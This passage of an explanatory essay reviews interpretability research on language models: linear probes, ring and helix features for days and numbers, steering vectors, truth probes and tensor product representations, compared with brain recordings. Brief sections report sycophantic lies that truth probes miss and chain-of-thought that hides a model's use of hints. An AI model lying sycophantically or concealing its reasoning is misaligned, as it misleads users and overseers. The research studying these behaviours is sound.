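The same method gives mixed results for concepts in ordinary language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that linear probes could recover the coordinates of named places from Llama 2. Garg predicted the coordinates using only two- to four-letter fragments of the names. The fragments explained 61% of the variance for places around the world and 46% for places in the United States. The probes did much better, so the model seems to have a linear map at that scale.

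Inside New York City, however, the fragments explained 33% of the variance (uncertainty range 29–37%). The probes explained 22% in the smallest model and 36% in the largest, so they may have detected only borough names and numbers in the text.

Another team probed a chat model for its users' age, gender, education and social class. The probes were 94–98% accurate, but a simple classifier that read only the conversations reached 92–98%, because the role-played users had been written to reveal these attributes. The result doesn't show whether the model represents them.

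Greedy decoders raise the same worry in neuroscience, but it is easier to address in language models because researchers have the model's complete input.

Lee and colleagues list many other concepts with reported directions, including the release dates of books, the sentiment of film reviews, political perspective, and the relation between a country and its capital. The Llama 2 study that found a direction for the capital relation did not find one for the relation between a part and its whole. Some of these directions also change what a model writes. When researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

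### Days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They took the directions that sparse autoencoders had found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped those that pointed in similar ways. The days of the week and the months each formed a ring in the correct order in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

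To find out whether models use such rings, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. At the token for the starting day or month, they moved the activity to another point on the ring and set the rest of the activity at that token to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activity vector did. They also tried points elsewhere in the plane of the ring, and found that the model read the day from the point's angle.

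Part of this result carried over to another context. In Mistral, the plane that the autoencoder had found without using these prompts worked nearly as well as a plane fitted to them.

GPT-2 had the rings but got only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts right, so a model can form a ring without being able to calculate with it.

Olah had suggested checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, to tell one continuous feature from seven separate ones. Engels and colleagues tried something close to this in Mistral and found that "very late" on a given day lay towards the next day on the ring, and "very early" towards the day before.

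Rings may be rare. The three in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a measure of how hard a feature is to split into simpler ones. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret. Perhaps there aren't many, or perhaps most have too many dimensions for their method.

### Steering across a ring

Steering with a fixed vector moves the model's activity in a straight line. If seven days are evenly spaced on a ring, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday lies only 22% of the way from the centre to the edge. That point is between 0.8 and 1.2 radii from every day, so it doesn't clearly represent any of them.

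Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions about days, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activity for each answer, then moved the activity from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's most likely answer passed through the values in between, in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between values that were not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day or month.

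They also compared distances between answers inside the model with distances between the model's output probabilities.

| Task | Correlation with output, distance along the curve | Correlation with output, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The activity came from layer 28 of 32, close to the output, so some resemblance is likely whatever the geometry of the earlier layers.

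*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports the same problem for a model's estimate of a quantity. Adding a vector to move the average of a bell-shaped estimate from 300 towards 700 made the estimate far too spread out by the time the average reached 500. Following the curve instead preserved the bell shape.

### Numbers on a coil

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) fitted a helix to the activity for numbers in addition problems. As the number grows, the activity moves steadily along one direction while also moving around circles. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, for example, the angle gives the last digit.

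Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and used it to replace the activity for the other 20%. This preserved the model's behaviour better than an equally simple description based on PCA. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work, so the shape isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Deleting the helix from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole layer. The helix wasn't enough for other tasks with numbers, so models must store more about numbers than the helix captures.

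The repeating circles resemble the phases of grid cells, but the helix also has a straight part. A weighted sum can recover the number's size from that part, whereas no weighted sum of the grid-cell phases gives the rat's position.

### A code based on size

The clearest exception to linear form comes from gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that process a sequence one item at a time. Csordás and colleagues showed in 2024 that these networks can encode an item's position by the size of its vector, so different positions form layers like those of an onion.

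A simplified version has a single unit that stores two yes/no answers. The first answer adds 1 for yes or −1 for no, and the second adds 0.1 or −0.1. The four possible totals are 1.1 (yes, yes), 0.9 (yes, no), −0.9 (no, yes) and −1.1 (no, no). The sign gives the first answer. From the lowest total to the highest, the second answer alternates no, yes, no, yes, so no single threshold separates yes from no. Yet changing the second answer from no to yes always adds 0.2, so its parallelism score is 1. A concept can therefore have a perfectly consistent direction even when no weighted sum can read it.

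This table compares the three codes with the kinds of non-linearity found in brains, and with the two conditions in Olah's 2024 note.

| Code | Nearest equivalent in the brain | Does it add to other concepts? | Does a longer vector mean more of the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring for days or months | Curved manifold, like head direction | Probably, but the edits did not test this | Yes in GPT-2, where distance from the centre tracked intensity |
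| Helix for numbers | Curved manifold, with a part that a weighted sum can read | Not tested | Only if the helix sits away from the origin, so that each number has its own ray |
| Concentric code in GRUs | Tangled variable, like position in grid cells | Yes, in the simplified version | No, because a shorter vector means a later position |

The rings, and probably the helix, are therefore linear in Olah's sense but don't give their concepts a single direction. Engels and colleagues accept this distinction, calling their features linear because each lies in a flat space with few dimensions, and non-linear only because that space has more than one. The concentric code fails Olah's conditions, but nobody has shown that large transformers use it.

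### Does a truth probe work on new statements?

In some layers of a language model, a weighted sum of activations can distinguish true statements from false ones only within one context. Some variables in brains are also readable by a weighted sum only within one context.

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a linear probe for truth fitted to one set of statements also works on other sets. Garg's reanalysis supports this. For statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier could predict from the wording alone whether the statement was true 97–99% of the time, so a probe's accuracy on the same kind of statement is weak evidence that it detects truth. But probes fitted to those comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier based on wording did no better than guessing.

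In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that how well a truth probe transfers depends heavily on the layer and the task. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted to statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10.

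A probe would do this if it had learned whether the city matches the country, because a match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. Match, negation and truth are related in the same way as colour, owner and turn in Othello, so they can't all have consistent directions in one layer. In the middle layers the direction for truth became dominant, and the probe worked on both kinds of statement.

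Transfer also broke down as the statements needed more steps to check. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) but failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with a user.

| Model | Probe fitted to | Tested on | AUROC |
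|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sums with one operation | Facts about cities, including negated ones and pairs of facts | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Counts over two cities | Counts over five cities | 0.57 (0.82 for a probe fitted to the longer lists) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Any one of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies | About 0.55 |
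| Llama 3.3 70B | Statements by a model told to play a dishonest person | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |

Poor transfer may not explain the failure on longer sums, because the activity for true and false versions overlapped heavily even along probes fitted to those sums. The counting result is a clearer failure of transfer, since a linear probe could decode the answer, but only along a different direction.

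Ying and colleagues then fitted one probe to all the domains together, and it worked well on each, including the lies. They conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specialized ones. But the joint probe shows only that truth is linearly decodable across these domains. A single decoder can also recover shape from the code with one unit per picture, even though that code has no shared direction for shape. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence for a general truth direction.

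They also explained why earlier studies had disagreed about how similar truth directions are. The ordinary cosine between two probes predicted only 56% of the variance in how well one would work on the other's data. A cosine that gives more weight to directions along which the activity varies a lot, an adjustment with a precedent in neuroscience, predicted 98%. Earlier comparisons may therefore have understated the similarity. For example, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) described most pairs of probes as nearly perpendicular because their ordinary cosines were below 0.5, though a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60 degrees.

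Changing what a model is trained to do can also change how closely its representations of different kinds of truth align. Probes fitted to the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, which had learned only to predict text. After the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, the scores fell to 0.62 and 0.59.

Model size may also matter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that only some models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models are more likely to have one. If that trend continues, tests on small models understate how consistent the directions are in the strongest models. But the failure on sycophantic lies occurred in a model with 70 billion weights.

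### How reliably does steering work?

If a concept had the same direction in every context and nothing else used that direction, steering by adding a vector along it would have the same effect on every input and no side effects. Most steering today has effects that vary across inputs, and it also has side effects.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model. Each vector was the average difference in the model's activity between paired answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. The vectors usually worked on average, but for many behaviours the effect varied greatly between inputs, and on some inputs it was the opposite of what was intended.

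The vectors worked more reliably when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, which is nearly the same as having a high parallelism score. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. However, vectors made from seven styles of prompt worked about equally well despite pointing in different directions. This suggests that a behaviour may not have one correct direction even when steering succeeds.

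Side effects are the bigger practical problem. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling two Gemma 2 models, including fine-tuning and asking for the concept in the prompt. Every method that changed the model's activity and expressed a concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage to the model's fluency, abilities or safety. For example, one method raised a concept's expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the average of the other scores by 0.12 on a normalized scale. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the intended effect often survived, but the side effects grew.

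A direction that works on one kind of input can also work on others. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, looked for a vector that would make models admit in their written reasoning that they had used a hint. Steering was reliable in only the largest of three models, Gemma 3 12B. In that model, vectors made with one type of hint or one set of questions also worked on others.

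A direction that works well for detection does not necessarily work well for control. Ying and colleagues tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward correct answers to factual questions with their truth directions. The domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the model's answers don't depend on the general direction.

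### Who did what to whom

A more basic limitation of a plain sum of concepts is that it ignores order. If a model represented "dog bites man" by adding one vector for each word, "man bites dog" would have the same representation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, make this point with number sequences, where adding one vector for each number gives the same result for 2, 1, 7 as for 2, 7, 1. A model could store "dog as subject" and "dog as object" as two unrelated concepts, but it would then need an enormous number of concepts, and nothing in the representation would show that both are about dogs.

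Zhang and McCoy propose that language models use tensor product representations, an idea from older research on how vectors can encode structure. Each word (a filler) and each slot in the sentence (a role) has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, the model multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, giving a table of products. The sentence's representation is the sum of these tables.

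Suppose "dog" is (1, 2), "man" is (2, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

| Sentence | Subject column | Object column | Plain sum of the two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Man bites dog | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) |

Weighted sums can recover the filler of each role as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. The concentric code in GRUs doesn't meet this condition, because its role vectors are single numbers, such as 1 and 0.1, and so all lie on one line.

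The proposal also predicts when a direction will carry over. Changing the subject from "man" to "dog" moves the activity the same way whatever the object is. But the cosine between that movement and the one produced by the same change in the object slot equals the cosine between the two role vectors, which is 0 in this example. A probe for "dog" fitted to subjects would fail on objects, even though the code is completely regular. The hippocampal maps in the chasing game look a little like this if position is the filler and the role is whose position it is. In that game, a decoder fitted to one prey gave reversed answers for the other.

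To test the idea, Zhang and McCoy fitted such representations to the activity of several networks. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed six numbers, the fit explained 94% of the variance. When they replaced the real vector with the fitted one, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. When Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B processed sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", the fit explained more than 60% of the variance.

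The figures for language models mainly support the claim that the parts of a simple sentence combine by addition. They don't show that fillers and roles are separate, because any filler–role code can be rewritten as a sum with one vector for each pair of word and slot, so a list of unrelated vectors for the pairs would fit at least as well. To test whether fillers and roles are separate, researchers could fit the filler–role model to data where some words appear only as subjects, then check whether it predicts the activity for the same words as objects.

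### Concepts that nobody has probed

If people can label examples of a concept, testing directly whether a model represents it linearly is better than inferring the answer from neuroscience. A researcher can fit a probe in some contexts, try it in others, compare it with a classifier that sees only the text, and edit the model's activity to see whether the output changes. Researchers can't do this for concepts they haven't thought of or can't label, such as whether a model is right about a question that people can't answer.

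Even then, results for other concepts in similar models are more relevant evidence than recordings from a monkey. They already suggest that a common variable that matters in many situations is likely to have a consistent direction, at least in the middle layers, and that a rare fact or a quantity the model has to calculate is less likely to have one. The recordings from hippocampus and prefrontal cortex support the same expectation, but the model results alone would lead to much the same one. The search for rings was also inspired more by small networks trained on modular arithmetic than by grid cells.

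The brain evidence could still be useful for models that don't exist yet. Lee and colleagues point out that each new model has its own activity space, so a result for one may not hold for the next. Most of the models that researchers have probed are transformers trained in similar ways, so agreement among them is weak evidence about a system with a different design. Brains differ from transformers far more than transformers differ from each other. A pattern that appears in both brains and transformers, such as shared directions for variables that many tasks use, is therefore more likely to hold in a new architecture than one seen only in transformers.
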